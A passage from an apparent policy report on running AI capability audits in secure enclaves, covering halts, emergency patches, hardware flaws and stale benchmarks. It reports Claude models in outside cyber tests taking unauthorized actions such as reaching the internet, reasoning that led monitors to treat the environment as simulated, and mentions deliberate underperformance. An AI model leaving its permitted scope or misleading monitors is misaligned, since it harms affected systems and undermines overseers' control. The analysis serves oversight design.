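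Neither of the two organisations that Anthropic could reach at first had noticed anything, so waiting for a complaint would not have ended the tests. While assembling records for METR in August, Anthropic found a fourth incident in transcripts that its first search had missed. It dated from January, so the fault was older than Anthropic had first thought. All four incidents came from tests built by the same partner. Halting only the three known tests might have left others running with the same fault, so the parties to an audit should stop everything that shares the faulty component.

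The halt meant several weeks without outside cyber tests of unreleased models. Reuters reported on 31 August that the tests had resumed. If the halt lasted until about then, it took about 27 working days, longer than the 20 that the EU's code of practice treats as adequate for most evaluations. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reported that Anthropic also paused its riskier training environments. The training pause matters to a regulator because, if only the tests stop, the developer loses nothing and may release the model unaudited. The agreement should therefore specify whether a release can go ahead while an audit is suspended.

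It should also say who sets the terms for restarting. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) lists the practices that it asked outside testers of models with reduced cyber safeguards to adopt:

- sandboxes with no internet access by default, checked before every evaluation;
- proof that each task can be solved, because models look for other routes when it can't;
- prompts that state the limits as instructions ("You should not access the internet") instead of as facts;
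- live monitoring that ends a run when the model leaves its permitted scope.

These conditions are sensible, but the developer wrote them. In a regulator's audit, a developer that could unilaterally stop the tests and then set the terms would control the harness without signing anything. New terms should go through the same approval as the patch. The reworded prompts can also shift the model's score.

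An enclave would have made the original fault less likely, provided the image blocked outgoing connections from the tested model as well as from the harness. It would also have made the fault harder to find, because Anthropic found the incidents by searching transcripts, and an enclave that releases only a score leaves none to search. Shutting down the enclave erases its memory. The harness should therefore save encrypted transcripts as it runs, with the key split between the two sides so they can decrypt the transcripts together in an emergency, preferably inside another enclave.

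A model's reasoning can mislead a reviewer. Anthropic tested monitors that read such reasoning after the fact, and the monitors missed the software-package incident because the reasoning led them to conclude that the environment was simulated. A log of attempted network connections is less likely to mislead.

### Revoking

Revocation doesn't stop an enclave that already holds the weights. Only the party that launched the enclave can switch it off, and that party may be the one under suspicion. The image could request approval from both sides' verifiers every ten minutes and shut down if either denies the request or doesn't reply. An outage at either institution would then end the run, so the harness should tolerate one or two missed replies.

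At the end of September 2021, Compound, a lending service on the Ethereum blockchain, released a faulty update that nobody could stop. Holders of its token, COMP, vote on changes to the software, and they had approved this one. It contained a mistake in the code that pays COMP rewards, so some users could claim far more than they were owed. About 280,000 tokens, worth more than $80 million at the time, were exposed. The software had an emergency pause, but it covered actions such as borrowing, not reward payments.

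Any repair to Compound's faulty contract had to go through the ordinary process, which took about seven days: two for review, three for voting and two of waiting. On 3 October, while the repair was still in that process, someone triggered a routine function that anyone could call. It moved about 202,000 more tokens, worth over $60 million, into the contract. Some recipients returned their tokens voluntarily. Seven days was a reasonable wait for adding code, but Compound should not have applied it to switching off a payment. Dstack's rule that even revocations must wait has the same weakness.

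Stopping an audit should block new runs and every way data can leave the enclave, including debugging output and uploads of stored answers. The parties can rehearse this by starting a run with mock weights, having one side stop it, and checking that nothing more comes out.

### When the hardware is at fault

A hardware flaw can make an enclave insecure even when its image is correct and approved. For instance, someone who steals a chip's signing key can produce a valid attestation for a machine with no enclave protection.

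In October 2025, researchers at Georgia Tech and Purdue University published an attack called TEE.fail. According to SecurityWeek's *New Attack Targets DDR5 Memory to Steal Keys*, it lets someone with physical access to a server extract keys from Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP enclaves, including keys that sign attestations. The attack also breaks the attestation of Nvidia's graphics chips. The Hacker News (2025) quotes the researchers as saying that attackers could run AI workloads "without any TEE protections". Intel promised no fix and maintained in *TEE.fail* (2025) that such physical attacks are out of scope. AMD said in *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) that it planned no mitigations.

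DDRop, published in September 2026, also needs brief physical access. SC Media's *DDRop attack bypasses Intel and AMD confidential computing defenses* reports that it can let an attacker fully control a TDX enclave and forge attestations, with more limited effects on AMD. A simple software patch isn't feasible, and Intel and AMD again placed the attack outside their threat models.

Most cloud customers can accept that answer because a stranger can't walk into the data centre, but in an audit the developer may own the data centre. The only remedy then is to move the run to servers that neither side can physically access, and the agreement should name a second provider in advance. AMD does sometimes fix flaws of this kind anyway, including the one described in its *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution* (2026).

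Weaknesses that a malicious host can exploit through software usually get a fix, but it can take months to reach customers. The Hacker News' *New Mior and Skyfall Attacks Let Rogue Cloud Hosts Steal Secrets* (13 November 2026) reported two attacks on AMD enclaves. Both let the host read an enclave's data, and Mior also lets it change the enclave's memory and fake the attestation report. AMD lists firmware for Mior and microcode for Skyfall, both dated 12 August, but it planned to give server makers the accompanying platform firmware only in November for Skyfall and December for Mior. Customers then have to get it from the server maker. An audit on affected rented AMD machines should stop, or move to other hardware, until the cloud company confirms the update.

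Vendors sometimes release a fix before they disclose the flaw. In November and December 2025, AMD shipped the fix for a flaw in the integrity of its enclaves. It disclosed the flaw only on 14 April 2026, in *SEV-SNP Routing Misconfiguration* (2026), which also lists the minimum firmware values that a verifier can require. Parties who raised their minimum with each new release would have been protected from this flaw for about four months before the disclosure.

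Other flaws require another review. In April 2026, researchers showed that a malicious host could infer sensitive data from TDX enclaves by watching how they use shared parts of the chip. Intel responded in *TDXRay* (2026) that software inside the enclave can prevent this by following Intel's guidance. For an audit, that means changing the harness or the libraries it uses, and both sides must approve the change.

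The parties can't suspend the audit for every notice. Between January and mid-November 2026, chip makers and researchers disclosed at least ten such flaws or batches of flaws, including high-severity TDX advisories from Intel in February (Intel, 2026) and August (Intel, 2026). Suspending the audit for five working days each time would take up more than a fifth of the working days in that period. When a notice appears, a named person on each side should check whether the audit uses the affected chip, whether anyone involved could carry out the attack, and whether a higher firmware minimum would exclude the machines at risk. If the higher minimum solves the problem, the audit needs only a new allowlist entry and perhaps a day's pause.

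### Patching narrowly

An emergency patch should start from the last approved version and change as little as possible. Installing the newest release would bring in the fix along with every other change made since approval. For example, a regulator using Inspect's 16 April version who installed a newer release to get the August fix for model-written code would have taken in some 40 to 50 releases along with it. Copying only the fix into the April version takes a programmer longer but saves the reviewers far more time.

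Switching off the faulty feature is often even better. If a scorer can execute text written by the model, the patch can remove that scorer and leave its questions unscored until the repair has gone through ordinary review. Removing code rarely opens a new way out of the enclave, but it can remove a check. Inspect's stopgap of 17 September, written in a hurry, let some tool calls run without the required approval.

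At 150 lines an hour, a 60-line patch takes under half an hour to read. If rebuilding the image and arranging signatures takes four hours, each side needs about four and a half hours for the patch and another 12 for the full review that ratifies it. The earlier batching example left 24 hours free every four weeks, which is enough for one emergency of this size. A second one in the same period would take time from the batch.

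### Signing with fewer people

The ordinary rule needs two of three key holders on each side. This rarely causes a delay on a normal day, but delays are more likely at night and on weekends. If each key holder has a 50% chance of being reachable within an hour, both sides can approve a patch in that time only 25% of the time. Requiring one signature from each side raises this to about 77% but weakens security. On the earlier assumption of a 2% annual chance of theft per key, the chance that a thief can sign for a given side rises from 0.12% to nearly 6% a year.

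The smaller quorum is worth using only when pausing the audit does harm, for instance because a model is about to go on sale without a finished audit. Otherwise, once the audit has stopped, waiting until Monday delays it by two days and leaks nothing.

Beanstalk, a project on Ethereum that issued a digital currency, had an emergency vote that was too easy to win. Ordinary votes took about a week, but a proposal with two-thirds of the votes could take effect after one day. An attacker made a proposal to send the project's funds to themselves, and nobody stopped it during the required day of public notice. On 17 April 2022 the attacker borrowed about $1 billion in cryptocurrency, used it to acquire more than two-thirds of the votes, passed the proposal, and repaid the loan, all in a single transaction. The project lost about $182 million, of which the attacker kept somewhat under $80 million.

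An audit can guard against each weakness the attacker used. Only people who held keys before the emergency should be able to sign, so that nobody can appoint a cooperative deputy after it begins. Every key holder should also receive a message and have the right to cancel during the 24 hours, as in the ordinary waiting period.

The emergency quorum should also have narrow powers. Beanstalk's emergency quorum could do anything, including empty the treasury. In an audit, it should be unable to replace the base image, open a network connection, raise the output limit or change the list of signers. The base image can enforce these limits if the harness loads after launch, as the tests do in the Cambridge prototype. If the harness is part of the measured image, only the reviewers can enforce them, and using the ordinary quorum is safer. Under these limits, a flaw in the base image can't be fixed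 quickly, and audits have to wait for the full review.

### Expiry, and the opposite problem in FIPS 140

An emergency patch should stop working after ten working days unless both parties ratify it. Otherwise a half-reviewed version stays in use because no one returns to finish the review. When the patch expires, the old faulty version must not return, so audits stop until the parties approve a version to run. They could allow one extension of five working days, but a second would let them use the emergency procedure in place of full joint approval.

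Under the US rules for cryptographic software, a patch has no such temporary status. Cryptographic modules must meet the FIPS 140 standard before federal agencies may use them to protect sensitive information. Accredited laboratories test a module, and a programme run by the US standards institute NIST and the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security reviews the results and issues a certificate. The certificate covers only the exact version tested, so if the vendor repairs a security hole, the repaired module isn't covered until the programme accepts the change. An agency can therefore have to choose between a validated module with a known hole and a repaired one without validation.

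Because of the review queue, this choice lasted a long time. In the first half of the 2020s, vendors commonly waited more than a year for the programme to finish reviewing a new module, and some waited about two years. Changes that only fix published vulnerabilities have a shorter route with limited retesting, but a laboratory must still do that work and the programme must accept it.

In January 2025, FedRAMP, the programme that authorises cloud services for federal use, addressed the conflict in a policy on cryptographic modules. The policy accepts an "update stream", meaning a validated module and the vendor's later patched versions, so a cloud company can install a security fix before the fixed version has its own certificate. This is close to an emergency patch in an audit, with the vendor's earlier validation as the reason for trust. However, the policy sets no ten-day limit for validating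 the patch afterwards, which would be impractical with queues of a year or more.

Under NIST's transition schedule, certificates for modules validated under the older edition, FIPS 140-2, were active only through 21 September 2026. Agencies may keep using those modules in existing systems after weighing the risk, but should not buy them for new ones. After that date, a vendor still waiting for FIPS 140-3 validation of a replacement had no active certificate to offer.

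FIPS 140 can affect an audit directly, because the harness needs a cryptographic library to decrypt the weights and questions. If the regulator is a US agency, it may have to use a validated library, and an urgent fix to that library could put the enclave out of compliance. The parties should agree in writing beforehand that fixing a known vulnerability takes priority over keeping the certificate, and get any exemption this requires. When they set the time limit for ratifying emergency patches, they should also reserve reviewers' time. If ratification joined the ordinary queue, patches would wait for approval as they do under FIPS 140, though on a smaller scale.

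### Reviewing and rerunning

The review after an emergency patch must establish which audits used the faulty version, and its first answer is often incomplete. After finding the fourth incident, Anthropic widened its search from 141,006 runs to about 481 million transcripts. A simple filter flagged 9.2 million of them for signs of internet access, which Claude then read. The wider search found no other case as serious. Anthropic also withdrew part of its first explanation. In July it had described the incidents as closer to operational failures because the models believed they were in a simulation. In September it concluded that the models' reasoning had been biased toward that belief despite considerable evidence against it. Early reports should go out quickly and be marked provisional.

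The reviewers should also ask how the fault got through. In April 2026, well before these incidents came to light, Anthropic froze all changes to its main training environments for about a month because new ones were arriving faster than its systems could check them. It required every repaired environment to pass a fresh check before use, and it flagged more than 10% of them for problems. Even so, human reviewers dismissed some of the automated warnings as false alarms. If an audit's emergencies keep coming from updates that reviewers signed, it needs a similar freeze more than another patch.

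What to rerun depends on the fault. After most scoring errors, rescoring the stored answers is enough. If a test reached real systems, the people affected need to hear about it first, and the test can then run again in a sealed environment. If questions leak, the regulator has to replace them, because rerunning the test can't undo the leak.

Hardware flaws leave more doubt, because a forged attestation looks like a genuine one and the regulator can't tell from it whether the audit was sound. The regulator can check by rerunning a random sample of the audit questions on repaired machines. If someone had altered 10% of the answers, a sample of 50 questions would miss all of them only about 0.5% of the time. This works if the harness fixes the model's randomness, so that an honest rerun gives the same answers, and if the developer still has the weights whose hash appears in the original report.

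## Finding stale tests and comparing scores across versions

Rerunning an audit helps only if the score still reflects what both sides approved the test to measure. An approved test can go stale without any change to its files, so the image keeps the same measurement and the attestation stays valid. There are four common causes, and a regulator can look for signs of each.

| Cause | Sign | Check |
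|---|---|---|
| The questions enter training data | A model solves tasks that nobody could solve from the text alone | Ask the model to complete a question from a fragment; compare its scores on exposed and sealed questions |
| Models reach the ceiling | Only two or three questions separate the best models | Count the questions that no model has solved |
| The grader is wrong | Strong models from different developers fail the same questions | Have experts mark those failures again |
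| The tools fall behind | Runs end at the token or time limit; another harness gives the same model a much higher score | Run a public model with a larger budget and newer tools |

These causes can raise or lower scores. In a test of dangerous abilities, leaked questions raise the score and can cause a false alarm. A grader that rejects right answers or a harness with outdated tools lowers the score and can hide a dangerous ability. In a test of whether a model refuses harmful requests, leaked questions make the model look safer than it is.

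### OpenAI's audits of two coding tests

SWE-bench Verified contains 500 real bugs from open-source Python projects. The model gets the bug report and the code, and the grader runs the tests that came with the human fix. Three experts had reviewed each problem before OpenAI published the set in August 2024. By February 2026 the best score had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, so OpenAI investigated whether the remaining failures came from the models or the test.

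OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes the audit of 138 problems that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 runs. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and they found serious flaws in 59.4% of the problems. The most common flaw, in 35.5%, was a test that accepts only one way of writing the fix. One such test imports a function called `get_annotation`, which the bug report never mentions, so a correct fix that uses another name fails. In another 18.8%, the tests check for features that the bug report doesn't ask for.

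That makes 82 flawed problems, or 16.4% of the set. If no model can solve them fairly, the highest fair score is 83.6%, and a model at 80.9% has almost reached it. These problems would explain about 27% of the failures of a model that scores 40%, but 86% of the failures of one that scores 80.9%. A faulty grader therefore matters more as models improve, and people may not notice it until models are close to the highest fair score. OpenAI also looked only at problems that o3 often failed, so it would have missed tests that accept wrong answers.

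The audit also found leaked questions. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. On one of them, it recalled a parameter from the release notes of Django, the project the task came from. OpenAI then had GPT-5 question three models, one each from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, about every problem for up to 15 turns. All three could reproduce the original fix or the exact wording of the problem for some tasks, and Google's needed only the task's ID in one case. A regulator could run this probe on its secret questions inside the enclave, so that no fragments of the questions reached the developer, and release only the number of questions the model recognised.

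OpenAI recommended a newer test, SWE-Bench Pro, as a replacement. The best pass rate on its 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports a second audit, in which an automated filter flagged 286 tasks. Investigator agents and a researcher confirmed that 200 of these were broken (27.4% of the test). Engineers, with five assigned to each task, counted 249 (34.1%). OpenAI settled on about 30% and withdrew its recommendation. The 445 unflagged tasks did not get the same review, so the true share may be higher.

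*SWE-bench Pro is even worse*, an independent audit of the full set, estimates that 15–24% of the tasks are unsolvable. A model that doesn't cheat could therefore score at most 76–85%, and the best models may already have reached that limit. Other faults raised scores. The engineers judged the tests too lenient in 9.4% of tasks, and The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that Artificial Analysis, which ranks models, had already dropped the benchmark because some models copied solutions from the projects' commit histories.

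Checking a test takes far more labour than checking a code update. Having five engineers review each of 286 tasks means 1,430 reviews. At an assumed hour per review, the team in the earlier backlog example, with 25 reviewer hours a week, would need 57 weeks. A regulator will have to let AI tools do the first pass, as OpenAI did, and have its experts review only the tasks the tools flag.

### FrontierMath's errors and its ceiling

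FrontierMath is a set of unpublished problems that mathematicians wrote and vetted for Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress. Its hardest part, Tier 4, originally had 50 research-level problems. According to the Chinese news report *AI数学的最后一道高墙，塌了！GPT-6 Astra刷穿FrontierMath Tier 4* (量子位, 2026), OpenAI found more errors in the set than expected, and Epoch then began its own audit. Two AI models screened the problems, and mathematicians checked them one by one.

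Epoch AI said on 11 May 2026, in a notice on *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4*, that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. It released the corrected version a month later. *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* lists 135 corrected problems and 12 removed ones, together 42% of the original 350. Tier 4 lost seven of its 50 problems, and 12 of the remaining 43 had needed correction.

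The corrected tier did not stay hard for long. When Epoch launched Tier 4 in July 2025, the best score was about 5%. On the corrected set, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 83.0%, Claude Fable 5 scored 90.2% and GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6%. Epoch normally leaves out the two public problems, so these scores correspond to solving 34, 37 and 40 of 41 problems. The top two models are three problems apart. In September 2026, Astra solved the last problem that no model had solved, and Epoch declared the tier saturated.

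OpenAI funded FrontierMath and has access to most of it, but Epoch withholds the rest, so Epoch can also check for leaks by comparing a model's scores on the two parts. Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* reports that on Tiers 1–3, GPT-5.4 Pro solved 52% of the problems whose solutions OpenAI has and 42% of the others. On Tier 4, it solved 25% of the problems OpenAI has and 55% of the withheld ones. Epoch found neither difference statistically significant.

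The check is weak with so few problems. OpenAI has the solutions to 237 of the 290 private problems in Tiers 1–3, which leaves 53 for comparison, so a score gap must exceed about 15 points to be distinguishable from chance. A regulator would need roughly 770 questions in each group to detect a 5-point gap even half the time. Keeping some questions in reserve therefore helps detect training on an entire leaked test, but hardly helps when only a few questions leak.

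### Tools and budgets that fall behind

The harness can lower a model's score even if every question is sound. Epoch AI's *Less than 70 percent of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models* reports that ChatGPT Agent solved 14 FrontierMath problems that no other model had solved. Epoch thinks the likely reason is that only ChatGPT Agent had a web search tool.

The changelog in Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* shows that Epoch raised the token budget for each FrontierMath problem tenfold in November 2025 because models increasingly ran out. In February 2026, Epoch upgraded the tools and limits in its version of SWE-bench Verified. According to Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified*, scores rose significantly, and its chart now leaves out earlier results by default.

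The choice of harness can change a model's score greatly. Buntz (2026), in *GPT-6 Astra scores 62.7% on interactive reasoning benchmark, near-perfect with custom adapter*, reports results on ARC-AGI-3, a test built from unfamiliar games. Astra scored 62.7% with the standard harness and 99.9% with an adapter made for OpenAI's models, which preserves the model's hidden reasoning between calls. In an audit, a developer has little reason to offer such an adapter if a higher score counts against its model. The regulator can ask which set-up produced the developer's own published scores, and treat a large gap between those scores and the audit's as a sign that the audit's harness is out of date.

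A spending limit has a similar effect. Epoch's successor to Tier 4 consists of 68 unsolved problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) reports that Astra solved two of them in the official run, which had a limit of $300 per problem. In further attempts with larger budgets, it solved three more, each costing more than $300. The regulator should therefore state the budget with the score and check how many runs ended because the money or tokens ran out.

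### How long a frozen test lasts

| Test | Start | End | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | August 2024: published | February 2026: OpenAI stops reporting scores | 18 months |
| FrontierMath Tier 4 | July 2025: best score about 5% | September 2026: every problem solved at least once | 14 months |
| SWE-Bench Pro | Best score 23.3% | Best score 80.3% | 8 months |
| METR's Time Horizon 1.1 | January 2026: released | May 2026: results above 16 hours declared unreliable | 3 months |

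A hard capability test therefore seems to last between 8 and 18 months, or less if the best models are already near its ceiling when it is introduced. A regulator that audits once a year should plan to renew such a test for every audit, or at least every second one.

METR measures a model's time horizon, the length of task, in human working time, that the model completes half the time. In January 2026 it estimated Claude Opus 4.5's time horizon at 320 minutes and the doubling time since 2024 at 89 days. A 16-hour limit is three times that horizon, so reaching it would take about 1.6 doublings, or about 140 days. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR added Opus 4.5 on 19 December 2025 and the 16-hour warning on 8 May 2026, 140 days later. The close match is partly luck, since both estimates have wide margins.

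At the same pace, a test meant to last two years would need tasks about 300 times as long as the best model can handle at the start. If that model can handle 320-minute tasks, the test would need tasks of about 1,600 hours, or about 40 weeks of work for one person. METR had human completion times for only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more, so building a test with tasks that long isn't feasible.

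Freezing a test is harmless in some situations and useful in others:

- Within one audit of about 20 working days, hardly anything goes stale, which supports fixing the version at the start.
- A regulator that only needs to know whether a model has passed a set level can keep using a saturated test. If the limit is 60%, a score of 98% still shows that the model is over it.
- An old, easy test is a good alarm. If a new model fails tasks that its predecessor solved, either the harness is broken or someone has made the model perform worse on purpose. Epoch likewise plans to treat such failures on its Erdős problems as evidence of a weaker model.
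- Leaked questions do not always spoil a frozen test. Epoch plans to drop any Erdős problem solved before a model's training data ends, and to compare all models on the rest. An audit could do the same if the regulator recorded when each question first left its control.

### Version numbers that track comparability

Every task in Inspect Evals has a two-part version such as 3-A, and Inspect Evals' *Task Versioning* sets out when each part must change. The number goes up when old and new results may no longer be comparable, for example after a change to the questions, the prompt, the scoring or a setting that affects the model's behaviour. The letter goes up when people have to run the task differently. Renaming an option from `max_toks` to `max_tokens` turns 3-D into 3-E, while a new prompt turns 3-D into 4-D. Neither part ever moves backwards, and one update can raise both.

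Inspect Evals' *Comparing Evaluation Results Over Time* gives an example with made-up scores for MLE-bench, a set of machine-learning competitions. Version 4-B gave models a longer time limit than version 3-A. GPT-4o scores 90.9% on 3-A and GPT-5 scores 95.5% on 4-B, an apparent gain of 4.6 points. The gain is 3.5 points when both models run on 4-B and 3.1 points when both run on 3-A. The standard errors are about 4 to 7 points, so all three gains could be noise.

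When an audit compares scores, it should use the number in the task version and can ignore the letter. But the number doesn't reflect changes to the harness, Inspect. Inspect Evals' *Running a Specific Version of an Evaluation Task* treats two results with the same number as comparable, which is true only if Inspect marked the answers the same way both times. Ten Inspect versions between July and October changed how it marks answers. Epoch is more careful and raises its own version number whenever it upgrades Inspect, even if it expects no effect on scores. The audit record should therefore contain both the task's number and the harness version.

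Sometimes a small repair is enough. In January 2026 Epoch found faults in two Tier 4 problems. One had a faulty grader, so Epoch regraded the stored answers, and five models gained a point. The other problem was itself wrong, so Epoch ran a corrected version on every model that had scored over 10%, and two solved it. Epoch did not rerun the weaker models, but because the test has 48 problems, their scores could be too low by at most about two percentage points.

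### METR's two revisions

METR changed its test twice in early 2026. The first change, in *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), added 73 tasks, removed 15 and revised 53, bringing the total from 170 to 228. METR also moved from Vivaria, its own harness, to Inspect. It re-estimated time horizons for 14 of its 33 models and left out the rest, partly because some were no longer available or were too old to work with the new set-up.

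The estimates did not all move the same way:

| Model | Old estimate (minutes) | New estimate (minutes) | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (November 2023) | 8.5 | 3.6 | −57% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 | 60 | +7% |
| o3 | 94 | 121 | +29% |
| GPT-5 | 138 | 214 | +55% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 | 320 | +11% |

Scores fell for weak models and rose for strong ones, so progress since 2023 looked faster, with a doubling time of 131 days instead of 165. METR ran five models on the old tasks in both harnesses to separate the effect of the harness from that of the tasks. GPT-4o and o3 did significantly better in Vivaria, but METR attributes most of the change to the new tasks and to random variation between runs.

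The second change was a correction to the statistics. METR fits a curve to each model's results that shows how the chance of success falls as tasks get longer, and the time horizon is the task length at which that chance is 50%. A setting in the fitting program had made all the curves slightly too flat, and METR fixed it on 3 March. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) reports that recent models' horizons fell by up to 20%, while earlier models' changed less. METR needed no new runs because it could refit the curves to its existing results.

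Strong models are more sensitive to such choices because the test has few long tasks to determine the upper end of their curves. When METR replaced all of Claude Opus 4.6's failures on tasks under 15 minutes with successes, its horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, because the curve could now drop more steeply. Leaving out the public tasks instead lowered the horizon by 40%, from 12 hours to just over 7. METR suspects this drop was due to chance, since a few tasks that the model did very well on account for most of the difference, and Anthropic says it did not train on them.

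Both sides of an audit have to approve the program that turns marks into a headline figure, because it is scoring code. They should also store the mark for every question so they can apply a corrected formula to the old marks without rerunning the model.

### A bridge run

When a new version changes the questions or the harness, the stored marks no longer help, and the parties need a bridge run, which tests the old model on the new version too. Suppose the old model scored 62% on the old test. The regulator replaces the test, and the new model scores 60%, an apparent fall of 2 points. In the bridge run, the old model scores 55% on the new test, 5 points below the new model.

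| | Old test | New test |
|---|---|---|
| Old model | 62% | 55% |
| New model | not run | 60% |

The old model scores 7 points lower on the new test than on the old one. When both models take the new test, the new model scores 5 points higher. If the test measures a dangerous ability, the raw scores make the new model look slightly safer when it is probably more capable. A developer would prefer the raw comparison, so the audit agreement should require the bridged one.

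The regulator's certainty about the gain depends on the number of questions. With 500 questions, and treating the two scores as independent, the gain of 5 points has a 95% interval from about −1 to 11, which includes zero. Comparing the models question by question is more precise. If the new model alone gets 75 questions right, the old model alone gets 50, and both are right or both are wrong on the other 375, the interval narrows to about 0.6 to 9.4 points, which excludes zero. The enclave has to release only the two counts, 75 and 50, which take up about 18 bits.

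A regulator may also want to translate the new score back to the old scale, for instance because a law requires extra safeguards above 65% on the old test. Adding the 5-point gain to the old model's 62% gives 67%, but the interval runs from about 61% to 73%, so the regulator can't tell from the bridge whether the new model is over the limit. It would be better to set a new limit when approving the new test. Errors also add up if the regulator compares each model only with its predecessor. After five revisions, the total gain is uncertain by about 10 points either way. Running the first model again every few revisions avoids this.

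### When the shift differs between models

Translating a score between versions assumes that the new test is harder by the same amount for every model, which can be very wrong. METR's new estimate of GPT-4's horizon was 42% of the old one. Applying that factor to GPT-5 would turn its old estimate of 138 minutes into 58, but METR's new estimate was 214, more than three times as much. Each estimate has a wide margin of error, but a bridge model should still be close in ability to the models it connects.

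To find out whether the shift differs, the regulator has to run the new model on the old test as well. The table continues the example with three possible results.

| New model on the old test | Gain on the old test | Gain on the new test | Possible explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 67% | 5 points | 5 points | The new test is equally harder for both models |
| 71% | 9 points | 5 points | The new model has trained on leaked old questions |
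| 58% | −4 points | 5 points | The old harness holds the new model back |

With 500 questions in each version, the two gains have to differ by about 6 points before chance becomes an unlikely explanation. So the regulator could identify the third case but could not tell the second from the first. In the second and third cases, the new test is the better guide. If the regulator finds neither a leak nor a limit in the old harness, the two versions may measure different skills, and the regulator should report both gains. METR similarly concluded that the new tasks in its own revision probably come from a slightly different range of difficulty.

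The parties should do the bridge run when they approve the new version, while the old model is still available. METR ran two older models on its new tasks just before their developers withdrew them, and it had to use the old harness to do so. In an audit, the developer can promise to keep the old weights. A public open-weight model can never be withdrawn, but once newer models surpass it, the change in its score is a poor guide to the change in theirs, so it is safer to run both the developer's old model and a public one.

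The allowlist needs an exception for bridge runs, because a retired version is otherwise allowed only to finish audits that began with it. Both sides can sign an audit record that names the two versions and two models and allows nothing else. If they revoked the old version because it could leak weights or questions, they should not run it even for this, and the only safe comparison is to run both models on the new test.
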